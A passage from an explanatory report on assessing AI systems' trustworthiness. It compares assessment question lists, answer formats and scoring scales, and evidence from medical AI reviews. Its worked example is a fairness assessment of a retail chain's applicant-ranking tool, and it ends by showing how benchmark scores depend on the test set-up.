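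The researchers tried the question bank on eight AI projects at an Australian research organisation, ranging from drug discovery to tracing cuts of meat back to the animal. For each project they chose three to five questions per principle and interviewed up to four team members for about an hour and a half. The first round used questions from levels 1 and 2, and a second round a few months later used the more detailed questions from level 3. Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their work well. One drug discovery project leader had never considered who owned the chemical formulas in university repositories until it came up in the interview.

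The trials also exposed practical problems. Teams at an early stage could say little about accuracy. The first interviews were too short, and participants talked longest about topics they already knew, such as privacy. They found the number of questions excessive for the purpose and suggested asking fewer about lower-risk systems. They also recommended matching questions to a project's stage, so the researchers labelled each question with a stage. The project leaders could answer at all three levels because they were researchers. Lee and colleagues expect this to be harder in companies, where people may know only their own part.

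In a second case study, the researchers worked with investors who wanted to examine how companies manage AI. They interviewed 28 companies and reduced the question bank to 42 sub-questions, which they paired with metrics so that a company could not just answer yes. For example, the metric for reporting serious incidents is the number of incidents the company has disclosed to outsiders. This is better than a yes-or-no answer, but a company with a score of zero may have had no incidents or may have disclosed none of them. The investors also wanted instructions for judging companies' answers, which the researchers wrote for this framework but not for the whole bank.

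Lee and colleagues consider the bank effective at identifying risks, and the drug discovery interview is a good example of a question working as intended. But the bank's creators took part in both case studies, and they did not compare it with a shorter list or with an open conversation with an experienced assessor. The trials provide stronger evidence that 245 questions are too many for most projects than that the bank contains the right questions.

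### How short can a list be?

*An Abbreviated Assessment List to Support the Responsible Development and Use of AI* (2021), by contrast, condenses ALTAI into 15 questions on three topics: effects on users, technology and governance. Dignum, Nieves and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden designed the list as a quick scan, mainly for applications that organisations share through AI4EU, a European catalogue of AI tools.

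They say the short list reflects an organisation's understanding of and concern for trustworthiness, but does not fully measure the quality of the system. It is not an in-depth assessment or evidence of legal compliance, and it does not replace the full list.

Dignum and colleagues assign two of their questions to fairness. A single question covers how the organisation deals with effects on the rights to safety, health, non-discrimination and freedom of association. The other is whether everyone can use the system regardless of language, disability or income. The ranking tool's vendor could get full marks on both even if the tool ranked older applicants lower. The chain could still sensibly use a quick scan to choose which of five products to assess properly.

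### Tests for a good sub-question

Each sub-question should cover only one matter. The tenth question on the Umeå list covers both whether development is participatory and multidisciplinary and what access people have to the code, but all the substantive answers are about the code. A team of five programmers with identical backgrounds could therefore receive the highest score by publishing its code and accepting contributions.

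The terms in a sub-question need definitions that two people would apply in the same way. Borg and colleagues criticise ALTAI for requiring a definition of fairness without proposing any. For Company X, they defined fairness as the absence of "unwanted bias" that gives privileged groups a systematic advantage, which leaves open who decides what is unwanted. "Selection rate" is much easier to define. For the ranking tool, it is the share of a group's applicants that the tool places in the top ten.

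The evaluator should also specify who should answer each question. The expert group recommends a multidisciplinary team that may include developers, data scientists, purchasing staff, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. But most of its questions are addressed to "you", which is ambiguous when one company builds a system and another uses it. For example, the vendor could correctly answer yes to "Did you test for specific target groups?" while the company using the system correctly answers no.

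Finally, the evaluator should know what evidence would support an answer before asking a question. Several of ALTAI's questions begin "Did you consider", and it is hard to imagine a document that would prove somebody didn't consider something. Asking "What did you decide, and when?" at least leads to a dated record. If the evaluator can't think of evidence that would contradict a reassuring answer, she should rewrite the question.

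### Five fairness questions for the ranking tool

The chain replaces ALTAI's 15 questions on unfair bias with five of its own:

| | Question | Who answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Which groups could the tool treat worse, and how did the chain identify them? | The evaluator | List of groups with reasons; notes of talks with staff and applicants' representatives |
| F2 | What selection and error rates did tests find for each group? | The chain's data analyst | Table of rates, with the number of applicants in each group |
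| F3 | Who set the acceptable difference between groups, and on what ground? | The head of recruitment | Dated decision with reasons |
| F4 | Do the test applicants resemble this employer's applicants? | The chain's data analyst | Comparison of the two sets by age, type of job and work history |
| F5 | What happens when a difference exceeds the limit? | The head of recruitment | Written procedure with a responsible person and a deadline |

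The rule that a question should cover one matter at a time is most important when the respondent can give only one answer, such as a tick in a box. It is less important for F1 and F3, which each have two parts, and for F2, which calls for two rates, because these are open questions and the evaluator records each part separately. F1 and F3 include a second part because a list of groups or a limit is hard to judge without the reasons for it.

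**F1** builds on the groups named in the scope. The second half matters because organisations tend to list only the groups they have data on. Ethnic origin stays on the chain's list even without data, and its row in the table for F2 will read "not measured". A good answer also explains how the tool could disadvantage each group. For instance, the tool might treat a five-year employment gap as a lack of experience, which would affect many parents.

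**F2** needs both rates because either can mislead on its own. If the tool selects 12% of applicants over 50 and 22% of the others, the reason could be that a smaller share of the older applicants have a forklift licence. The error rate, which is the share of a group's *suitable* applicants whom the tool leaves out of the top ten, helps to test that explanation. With only ten places, the tool will leave out some suitable applicants from every group, but it should do so at about the same rate. To judge suitability independently of the tool, two recruiters read a random sample of last year's applications without seeing the scores. Using last year's hiring decisions instead would take less work, but if those decisions were biased, a tool that copied them would appear to make no errors.

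**F3** concerns a judgement that testing cannot settle. The chain could justify a strict limit because reading a few more applications takes little effort, or a looser one when posts attract few applicants and chance alone produces large differences. The answer is poor if the vendor measured a gap of ten percentage points and then chose a limit of twelve. The date on the decision shows whether the limit came before the results. ALTAI's question about consulting affected communities is also relevant, since older applicants may have views on what difference is acceptable.

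The answer to **F4** determines how much the chain can rely on the figures in F2. If the vendor tested the tool on a bank's applicants, most of them may have had degrees and tidy, similar CVs. The chain's applicants include school-leavers with half-page CVs and people returning to work after ten years. The chain's own trial on last year's applications should do better on F4, unless the chain has since started advertising somewhere new.

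**F5** is a process question, and the evaluator should press for details. If the answer is "We would inform the vendor", the tool would keep running. A better answer is that the head of recruitment suspends the ranking for that type of job within two working days, and recruiters read every application until a new test result is within the limit. The evaluator can then check whether twenty recruiters have time to do that.

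The five questions do not cover everything ALTAI includes under fairness. The chain keeps separate questions on accessibility, such as whether a recruiter can use the ranking with a screen reader, and on consulting the people affected. It drops the question about bias training for developers because it cannot verify the training and F2 will show more directly whether the tool treats groups differently. The chain cannot establish the content validity of the remaining questions, meaning whether they cover fairness well enough, by rereading its own list.

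## Deciding what answers to allow: yes or no, grades and "don't know"

The evaluator now has a list of sub-questions and has to decide which answers to allow. The easiest choice would be to accept only yes or no. But if the vendor truthfully answers yes to "Did you test for bias?", the head of recruitment still doesn't know what the test found or whether it is relevant to her applicants.

### What a yes or no leaves out

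A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much or how well something was done. If 14 of a company's 20 recruiters attended the vendor's training on an AI hiring tool, neither "yes" nor "no" accurately answers whether the recruiters have been trained. Asked whether it tested the tool, the vendor could answer "yes" after using either 50 invented CVs or 50,000 real applications.

Allowing only yes or no can also make an untested system look like a failed one. If the question is "Have tests shown that the tool treats older applicants fairly?", the answer is no both when tests found discrimination and when nobody ran any. The chain should probably return a tool that discriminates, but test one that hasn't been tested.

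Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* that a yes or no answer is not enough for a considered opinion on trustworthiness, because designers must also justify choosing one safeguard over another. When they applied ALTAI to a smartphone tool that looks for early signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, they therefore answered in prose and added a column of comments.

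Because Amram and colleagues answer in prose, readers can check their reasoning. Under human agency, they answer that there is no risk of over-reliance because the tool only does pre-screening. But their comments on explainability cite research in which the least experienced clinicians followed an AI tool that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they had been confident in it, and in which faulty AI also misled experienced clinicians. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and a reader could not have noticed this if the answer on over-reliance had been a bare "no".

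Prose answers can also be no more informative than a yes. The whole answer on the tool's social impact is that the system contributes to the purposes of "P5 medicine", the patient-centred approach that the paper advocates. The answer on society and democracy is the same sentence.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, also find simple yes-or-no checks insufficient for AI models. They propose borrowing a tool from aviation safety, the assurance case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. They try it on a system that shortlists job applicants.

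The only fault inherent in binary answers is that they can't show degree. Some of the other faults that critics find are easy to fix without grades. On many yes-or-no questions, an organisation can get a yes for having a procedure, whether or not it works, but evaluators can ask about a result instead, such as "Is the difference in selection rates below five percentage points?" They can also require a rationale with every yes, and add "unknown" as a third option so that untested systems no longer look like failed ones.

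### Where yes or no is enough

Some questions need only a yes or no because their answers don't vary by degree, so grading them would only add work. For example, automatic rejections are either on or off, and the contract either allows the chain to return the tool or doesn't.

Binary answers are also quick. The chain has 41 of ALTAI's main questions to answer before launch, and writing a page on each would use up much of its 90 days. If it were choosing among five products, it could compare the vendors' answers directly, provided that all five understood the questions the same way. A clear yes or no can also determine what to ask next. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) note in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* that ALTAI's web version chooses questions based on earlier answers.

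Yes-or-no questions also leave fewer borderline cases to argue about. A yes-or-no question has one boundary between answers, and a three-grade scale has two. VDE-SPEC, a German specification that rates aspects of trustworthiness from A to G, has six, and two evaluators can disagree at any of them. But a mistake at the single boundary matters more, because an evaluator who hesitates between no and yes may get the whole answer wrong, while one who hesitates between "partly met" and "met" is at most half a point out.

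Yes-or-no answers suit legal thresholds because a system is either high-risk or not, but the questions can still be hard to answer. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) studied how practitioners use a questionnaire to classify systems under the EU's AI Act. In a follow-up survey answered by ten of the eleven participants, only half agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help. Only 25% had found the wording of the questions difficult, but members of the research team had been in the room and had sometimes explained it.

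The researchers also offered the option "I do not remember". A quarter of ten people is not a whole number, so they presumably left out those who chose it. This is reasonable, but it means the 25% is a share of fewer than ten people. Any questionnaire that allows such answers should state how many people or questions its percentages cover.

For a legal threshold, the evaluator should record a yes or no and the facts that support it. A lawyer can easily check an answer such as "High-risk: yes, because the tool ranks job applicants."

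### Is ALTAI a yes-or-no list?

Descriptions of ALTAI's answer format differ. In *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (2024), Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues call ALTAI a list of 135 yes-or-no questions. Zhou and Chen call the questions "mostly" yes-or-no checks. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham reviewed the web tool in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) and found a mixture of multiple-choice questions and text boxes.

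The document largely supports the first two descriptions. Most of its questions begin with "Did you", "Is" or "Could". A few need another kind of answer, such as how exposed the system is to cyberattacks, which environmental impacts the organisation has identified, and how long it will provide security updates. One question lists types of human oversight and lets the organisation choose all that apply. But the instructions from the High-Level Expert Group on AI don't require yes or no answers, so a team may answer in prose, as Amram and colleagues did.

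The web tool goes further. According to Rajamäki and colleagues, an organisation finishes each section by rating itself on five levels:

- 0: non-existing
- 1: completely inadequate
- 2: almost adequate
- 3: adequate
- 4: fully adequate

This rating is separate from the questions that lead to recommendations. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* explains that answers to questions marked in blue contribute to the recommendations, and that an organisation assesses its own compliance where the text is red.

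Scores and recommendations can therefore diverge. Rajamäki and colleagues had the leaders of three pilot projects on technology for older people complete the tool. All three projects received recommendations on transparency, which scored best overall, but only one received any on technical robustness and safety, which scored worst. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a similar result for an industrial system that scored lower on two requirements but received no recommendations for them.

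The web tool therefore offers grades as well as yes-or-no answers, but the grades are not much more informative. The scale for rating a measure goes from "completely inadequate" straight to "almost adequate", with no level in between. Radclyffe and colleagues also found that the tool does not show users how much each question contributes to the final scores. The team behind AgeX, the dental X-ray program, considered its environmental impact negligible, yet societal and environmental well-being had the program's second-lowest score. A reader of *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* cannot tell from the number what lowered it.

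### Three medical tools on a three-point scale

A simple alternative is to score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, tried this on three commercial tools: one that detects a cancer in images of tissue, one that checks X-rays to see whether a breathing or feeding tube is in the right place, and one that detects a cancer on X-rays. Only the last was already on the market.

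The researchers found participants through an open call in 2021. Six responded, but the questionnaire did not suit every kind of system. One tool made no predictions, and another did not learn from data. A third respondent gave up because their tool combined several models and reporting on all of them was too difficult.

The questionnaire had 78 questions. For each remaining tool, a data scientist who had helped develop it answered them alone, and the researchers clarified the answers in a call of 45 to 60 minutes. Two assessors, with expertise in machine learning and epidemiology, then scored the answers to 67 of the questions for transparency. An answer received 0 if it did not give the information, 0.5 if it gave part of it and 1 if it gave enough. The assessors also scored the answers to 42 of these questions for trustworthiness, based on whether each answer met a requirement drawn from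 ethical guidelines.

| Questions scored | Cancer in tissue | Tube position | Cancer on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use (8) | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Machine learning technology (12) | 66.7% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| Training data (24) | 68.8% | 62.5% | 60.4% |
| Law and ethics (8) | 62.5% | 37.5% | 56.3% |
| Technical validation (13) | 30.8% | 61.5% | 80.8% |
| Caveats for use (2) | 0.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
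| **Transparency, total (67)** | **59.0%** | **67.2%** | **67.2%** |
| **Trustworthiness, total (42)** | **48.8%** | **52.4%** | **64.3%** |

The section scores are more useful than the totals. Two tools tie at 67.2% for transparency, but one company shared its source code and had gaps in its validation, while the other had done most of the validation and kept its code secret. A hospital might reasonably care much more about the validation than the code. Fehr and colleagues suggest that overall scores may not be comparable between tools.

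The trustworthiness totals need even more caution. The scoring method gave a question the same score for trustworthiness as for transparency, so the two totals differ only because they cover different questions. For example, the trustworthiness total leaves out all 12 questions on technology. The tube-position tool had 11 of those 12 points, which is a large part of why it drops from 67.2% for transparency to 52.4% for trustworthiness. The drop does not mean that the assessors examined the tool's behaviour and found problems. They also had no way to verify the companies' answers.

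Two of the questions were about whether a tool is suitable for any setting or only for particular ones. The company with the tube-position tool replied that hospitals could use it anywhere for its intended purpose. This clear answer would have earned a yes on a yes-or-no question about whether the company had defined where the tool works. The assessors gave it 0 for both transparency and trustworthiness because the company had too little evidence for the claim. Fehr and colleagues assume that every medical AI product has limits, which its supplier should disclose. A supplier that claims to have found none has to show that the tool passed tests in enough outside settings.

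The follow-up call supported their suspicion. The respondent said the company did not recommend the tool for one of the outcomes it was built to predict, because it had predicted that outcome poorly. The respondent also said that nobody should use the tool on children, because it had not been tested on them. The ranking tool's evaluator should be just as sceptical if the vendor writes "suitable for all retail jobs".

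Fehr and colleagues wonder whether three points are too few for the scale and suggest trying five or ten. More points would help only if assessors could tell neighbouring ones apart. The researchers found it hard to judge whether a company had looked into all possible sources of bias, and an assessor who can't decide between 0.5 and 1 will not find it easier to decide between 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale.

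### A level counts only if it is fully met

Defining each level in writing improves a scale more than adding levels does. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly at two US national laboratories, defines four levels for each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Level 1 means nobody has properly addressed the dimension, and levels 2, 3 and 4 mean basic, systematic and comprehensive work on it.

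For performance, the levels are roughly these:

- **Level 1:** performance is unknown.
- **Level 2:** the developers know how the system performs on at least one similar task.
- **Level 3:** they have tested it systematically on the task in question and estimated at least one relevant uncertainty.
- **Level 4:** they know its performance in every relevant respect, have estimated the uncertainties and their sources with known confidence, and have measured how well people do their own work with it.

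Like the assurance levels for audits, these levels measure how much people know about the system rather than how good it is, so they are of little use unless the test results are reported with them.

A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's criteria. In their examples, Steinmetz and colleagues award the highest level that the system fully meets. They write that the score should be the "lowest level entirely satisfied", but they must mean the highest, because using the lowest would leave systems at the bottom however much work their developers had done.

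The main example is ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4, answering questions about nuclear science for an analyst who checks whether countries comply with non-proliferation agreements. ChatGPT had done well on public science tests, but those tests did not focus on nuclear science, and it gave the analyst no measure of uncertainty. It therefore received level 2 for performance, and level 2 for bias and robustness for similar reasons. It also received level 2 for safety. OpenAI tested its models against misuse before release but did not publish the detailed results, and the analyst's questions went to an outside company. It received level 3 for usability because it had an intuitive interface and good documentation.

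Transparency got only level 1 because ChatGPT missed one criterion for level 2. It could explain its answers after the fact, which counts towards that level, but users had no access to the model's internal weights and so could not examine how it really worked.

This strictness prevents a developer from making up for a missing test with good documentation. The second example, an earthquake-detection system based on a model called PhaseNet, shows the drawback. Researchers had identified some sources of bias in the system and measured bias in its data, but they had not estimated its robustness, so it got level 1 for bias and robustness. Level 1 means that nobody has measured or considered either, so a developer who had never thought about bias would get the same score. The all-or-nothing rule recreates the main fault of yes-or-no answers at every boundary between levels. Steinmetz and colleagues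 reduce this problem by noting beside the score which higher criteria a system meets.

The retail chain uses the strict rule for "met" and answers "partly met" when there is real progress short of that, with a rationale that identifies what is missing. The evaluator writes down what "met" requires before looking at any answers. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* offers a model. For human oversight, it calls for clear ways to overrule the system, honest communication of how confident the system is, and a fixed fallback for cases of low confidence. If the ranking tool had only the first of these, the answer would be "partly met", and the chain would know to ask the vendor for the other two.

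### "Not applicable", "unknown" and "not disclosed"

Fehr and colleagues gave 0 to missing answers, "don't know", "not able to disclose" and unjustified claims that a question did not apply. They usually also gave 0 to a plain "no". This is sensible for a transparency score, because no company can gain by withholding an answer. But anyone who has to act on the result needs to know which of these answers led to the zero.

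Their own cases illustrate this. The company with the tissue tool had not examined whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. The company with the tube-position tool couldn't, because its data contained no information about who the patients were. Both scored 0, although the first company needs to run a test and the second needs new data before it can do so. The company with the X-ray cancer tool said it had looked for differences between groups and found none, but it scored 0.5 because it would not share the details. A customer could ask to see its results under a confidentiality agreement.

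The retail chain therefore allows three answers besides its grades:

- **Not applicable** means that the question does not arise for this system and use. As with the 11 questions that the chain has already dropped, the evaluator writes down the reason.
- **Unknown** means that the evaluator has found no answer so far. Someone has to look for one, so the evaluator adds a name and a date.
- **Not disclosed** means that the vendor has the information and refuses to share it. More testing by the vendor won't help here. The chain can negotiate, run its own test or count the refusal against the tool.

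None of these answers gets a number. Entering 0.5 for an unknown answer would record ignorance as partial success. If the questionnaire's software has no "unknown" option, the evaluator should keep a separate list of the questions they can't answer instead of picking the nearest grade.

### The ranking tool, answered twice

With a single question, "Did you test for bias?", the fairness assessment is over in a minute. The answer is yes. With the five questions from the previous section, the first round of answers looks like this:

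| | What "met" requires | Answer | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A list of groups with reasons, and notes of talks with staff and applicants' representatives | Met (1) | The list has five groups and explains how the tool could disadvantage each. Notes of the talks are on file. |
| F2 | Selection and error rates for every group, or a good reason why nobody can measure them | Partly met (0.5) | The vendor's report contains selection rates by age and sex. It has no error rates and nothing on disability or employment gaps. |
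| F3 | A dated limit on differences between groups, with reasons | Not met (0) | The head of recruitment has not set a limit. |
| F4 | A comparison showing that the test applicants resemble the chain's | Unknown | The vendor's report does not describe the test applicants, and the chain has not yet asked about them. |
| F5 | A written procedure with a responsible person and a deadline | Met (1) | The head of recruitment must suspend the ranking within two working days. Recruiters then read every application. |

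The vendor's yes is accurate despite all this, because it did test for bias. But it measured only part of what the chain needs, on people who may be nothing like the chain's applicants.

The rationales also show a problem that can't be seen from the grades alone. F5 is "met" because the chain has a proper procedure for differences that exceed the limit, but F3 shows that there is no limit, so nothing can trigger the procedure. The evaluator keeps the grade for F5, since the procedure meets the definition, and adds a note that the procedure will not work until the head of recruitment has dealt with F3.

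She can do that in an afternoon. She has already seen the vendor's selection rates, but she can still set the limit before the chain runs its own trial.

F4 takes longer because it depends on the vendor. The evaluator asks the vendor to describe the test applicants by age, type of job and work history, and allows two weeks for a reply. If the vendor refuses, the answer changes from "unknown" to "not disclosed", and the chain must rely on its own trial for F2.

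## Gathering evidence and judging its strength

The vendor replies on the last day of its two-week deadline that it will not describe its test applicants, because they came from another customer whose contract requires confidentiality. The evaluator changes the answer to F4 from "unknown" to "not disclosed" and now has to work out how much of the fairness assessment her other evidence can support.

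An answer has support if a sceptical colleague could read the rationale, find the evidence it refers to and agree that the evidence leads to that answer. "Automatic rejections are off" is only an assertion until the evaluator has opened the settings page herself and filed a dated screenshot that includes the version number. For F2, the colleague would need the table of rates, the applications behind it and a reason to think those applications are a fair test.

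### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind | Example for the ranking tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's documents | Manual, bias report | What the vendor built and what it claims to have found | Whether the claims are true, or hold for this employer |
| Test results | Trial on last year's applications | How the tool ranks known applications under stated conditions | What recruiters will do with the ranking |
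| Direct inspection | Opening the settings page | How this copy is set up today | Whether it will stay that way |
| Interviews | Conversations with recruiters | How people understand the tool, and problems nobody wrote down | What people do when nobody is asking |
| Incident records | Applicants' complaints, error logs | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | How common the harm is |
| Outside audit | Report by a testing firm | What people with less stake in the sale found | Anything outside the audit's scope, or in later versions |

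Different kinds of evidence can correct each other. Suppose 17 of the 20 recruiters tell the evaluator that they always check licences, and 13 of the 20 then invite the unlicensed applicant in the rehearsal. At least 10 of the 17 were wrong about their own habits. The evaluator should go by the rehearsal, though she would need more interviews to find out why they invited the applicant.

Incident records are easy to misread because a low count may mean few failures or few reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) draws on the problem reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects once a device is on sale. A doctor who later discovers a missed tumour can file such a report, but an applicant ranked fortieth rarely learns that nobody read the application. The chain can therefore learn very little from an empty complaints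 file.

### Four tests of strength

The evaluator can ask whether each piece of evidence is relevant to this use, independent of the vendor, current for this version and detailed enough to check.

The vendor's certificate from a bank is weak on relevance, since the bank's applicants are probably very different from the chain's. Evidence about the right product can also lack relevance if it addresses a different question. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) states its main finding in its title, though it relied on public registries and may have missed manufacturers' unpublished studies. Even so, a hospital that wants to know whether a device improves patient outcomes will usually find only evidence about something else, such as accuracy on stored images.

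The vendor's bias report lacks independence because the vendor chose the applicants, the measures and the results to print. Journal articles can have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined the authorship, funding and disclosures of studies of radiology products on sale in Europe. Of the 421 studies it added to an earlier review, only 188 (45%) were independent of the vendor. Dependence matters less when a finding is unfavourable to the vendor, so if the vendor admits in its report that the tool misreads CVs with two columns, the evaluator can believe it. The chain's trial isn't fully independent either, since the data analyst works for the company that chose the tool.

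The bias report is also out of date, because it covers version 4.0 and the chain has version 4.2. The two updates since then could have removed a bias or introduced one, so the evaluator should ask what they changed. If they changed the scoring model, the old rates are no longer evidence about the tool the chain would use.

Some evidence gives too little detail for anyone to check. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese product whose package insert reports that it met its success criterion of 70% in a test on 30 cases. A reader can't tell how far above 70% it scored or which patients it failed. A vendor's statement that "testing found no significant bias" also gives too little detail. If the test included only 40 older applicants, even a large difference might not be statistically significant.

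These tests don't add up to a score, because an independent, current and very detailed report on ranking surgeons would still be nearly worthless to the chain.

### What vendors publish

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined how much a member of the public could learn about medical AI already on sale. They assessed all 14 radiology products that one independent catalogue listed in the EU's medium-to-high risk class IIb in January 2023. They adapted the questionnaire from the 2022 pilot, added 15 questions from ALTAI, and answered all 55 questions using only public documents. These were the vendors' websites (at most ten minutes each), the catalogue, the EU's device database and open-access papers with a co-author from the vendor. One researcher scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

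The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Vendors described what their products do much more readily than whom they might fail:

| Information published at least in part | Products (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Input data and type of prediction | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance across demographic groups | 5 |
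| Potential harm from wrong predictions | 1 |
| Monitoring for bias | 0 |

Seven products had no public information about their training data. The one vendor that discussed harm from wrong predictions considered it negligible. Even the highest-scoring product, a breast-screening tool called Vara, carried no warning that it had not been tested outside Germany.

The four products without a published paper scored between 6.4% and 11.8%, and the other ten scored between 22.7% and 60.9%. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a vendor has published a study. The study's quality doesn't affect the score, because Fehr and colleagues scored only whether information was present. They left out papers by independent researchers, since they were measuring what vendors disclose, and they could not see what vendors tell customers or regulators. A hospital should take a score of 10% to mean that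 it has to ask the vendor for almost everything, not that the product is unsafe.

It is hard to tell whether disclosure has improved since then. Antonissen and colleagues found that the share of European radiology products with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% of 100 products in 2020 to 66% of 173 in 2023. But their data end in March 2023, two months after Fehr and colleagues collected theirs, so the rise largely came before the 2024 study's poor results. The share of studies independent of the vendor did not rise. It was 49% in the earlier review and 45% among the added studies, a difference that could be due to chance.

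More recent reviews from other countries find similar gaps. Kikuchi and colleagues read the latest package inserts available in June 2025 for all 20 AI radiology products Japan had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the product's stand-alone test, and 16 gave only the number of cases. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the public summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people whom a device classifies correctly). Only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity, although this was better than in the past. In Europe, according to *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026), the public device database is still incomplete and lacks details of how companies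 validated their products.

None of these reviews repeats the 2024 questionnaire on the same products, so they can't measure the change directly. There are more published studies than in 2020, but buyers still often can't find out who was in the test data, which is what the chain asked in F4.

### Evidence from every stage of a system's life

Several schemes specify in advance which evidence to collect at each stage, because an evaluator who doesn't request specific evidence will mostly receive what the vendor chooses to send.

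*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a catalogue of 21 controls, or specific checks, for five properties: reliability, transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness. Eight controls apply to data collection, five to training and eight to evaluation. The assessor chooses the relevant properties, defines them for the case and selects the controls. The assessor then collects evidence with each control and compares it with criteria set beforehand to reach a positive or negative decision.

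One example is a system that outlines tumours in MRI scans. For data diversity, the evidence must show scans from machines by at least three manufacturers, in three specified imaging modes. This is a good criterion because a third party could check it in an hour. The criterion for evaluation is much weaker because it requires only that somebody compared the model with one trained on pooled data. A model that did badly in the comparison would still pass.

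For the ranking tool, the catalogue would direct the evaluator to some evidence she might not have thought of. One control covers the correctness of labels in the training data. The vendor's labels are past hiring decisions at other companies, so if those companies turned away good older applicants, the tool was trained on mislabelled examples. But the catalogue links fairness only to controls on data and training, and to none of the eight evaluation controls, so an assessor who followed it strictly would never compare selection rates. It also doesn't cover deployment, when recruiters become involved.

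*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2023) closes both gaps by breaking each objective down into criteria, processes, documents and methods. For fairness, this includes identifying groups at risk, choosing a measure and an acceptable range, testing the model on unseen data and again on data from real operation, and monitoring it in use. The chain's five questions cover most of this before launch, and its second assessment after six months can cover the rest.

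### From evidence to an argument

A folder of test results doesn't explain why anyone should accept a conclusion. An assurance case, the method that Zhou and Chen borrowed from aviation, adds that explanation. It has three parts, which for the ranking tool could be:

- **Claim:** for shop-floor and warehouse posts, the tool leaves suitable applicants over 50 out of the top ten about as often as other suitable applicants.
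- **Argument:** the error rates for the two groups were similar on last year's applications, this year's applicants resemble last year's, and the version is the same.
- **Evidence:** the table of error rates, a comparison of the two years' applicants, and the version number on the settings page.

Writing out the argument shows what it depends on. If the chain began advertising on a website for retired people in the spring, the second step fails, however good the error rates are. The method's weakness is that the person who writes the case usually wants it to succeed and can pick evidence accordingly. The evaluator should therefore ask a colleague to find the step that fails.

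Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, build a whole process around such an argument, using ideas from automated driving. Its six steps are to:

1. specify the conditions in which the system is meant to work and what it must be able to do there;
2. plan disturbances and faults to test its robustness;
3. prepare data and test scenarios, labelled by the conditions they represent;
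4. run the system on them;
5. calculate measures for all seven European requirements;
6. argue from the results that the system is trustworthy, or decide that it isn't.

The argument in the last step has three parts: how much of the intended use the tests covered, how well the assessors know the cases in which the system fails, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The central idea is to compare the conditions in which people will use the system with the conditions tested. Any condition of use that was not tested is a remaining risk. Suppose some of the chain's applicants photograph a paper CV with their phones, but the vendor tested only typed files. The chain could test photographs too, or narrow the system's use by having recruiters read those applications themselves.

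Stettinger and colleagues express this remaining risk in equations that subtract one set of conditions from the other. The subtraction helps illustrate the risk, but it yields a number only after someone has decided how much each untested condition matters. They also leave the thresholds for acceptable risk to future agreement among those concerned, but their process still ends in a yes or no. For now, that answer depends on the assessor's judgement, and the equations shouldn't obscure this.

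### A test score needs its set-up

A score is evidence about a system under particular conditions, and changing those conditions can change the score greatly. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, AI models play unfamiliar turn-based games and have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

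The pattern was similar for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100%, but only with a special set-up. In "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard set-up. A buyer who compared the older model's 99.9% with the newer model's 70.3% would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had got much worse, although the newer one did better in both set-ups.

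The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without mentioning a set-up. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the set-up alone, which goes too far because a model still had to play the games. Both scores are real, but the higher one should matter more to a company that will run the model with OpenAI's own tools. A company comparing several developers' models needs scores from the same set-up.

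A ranking tool's score also depends on the test set-up. Suppose the vendor advertises that 80% of suitable applicants reach the top ten. If its test had 20 applicants per post, a tool that ranked them at random would place half of the suitable ones in the top ten. With the chain's 50 applicants per post, it would place only a fifth there. The evaluator should record the number of applicants per post beside the score, along with the version, the settings, the format of the CVs, and who decided which applicants were suitable.

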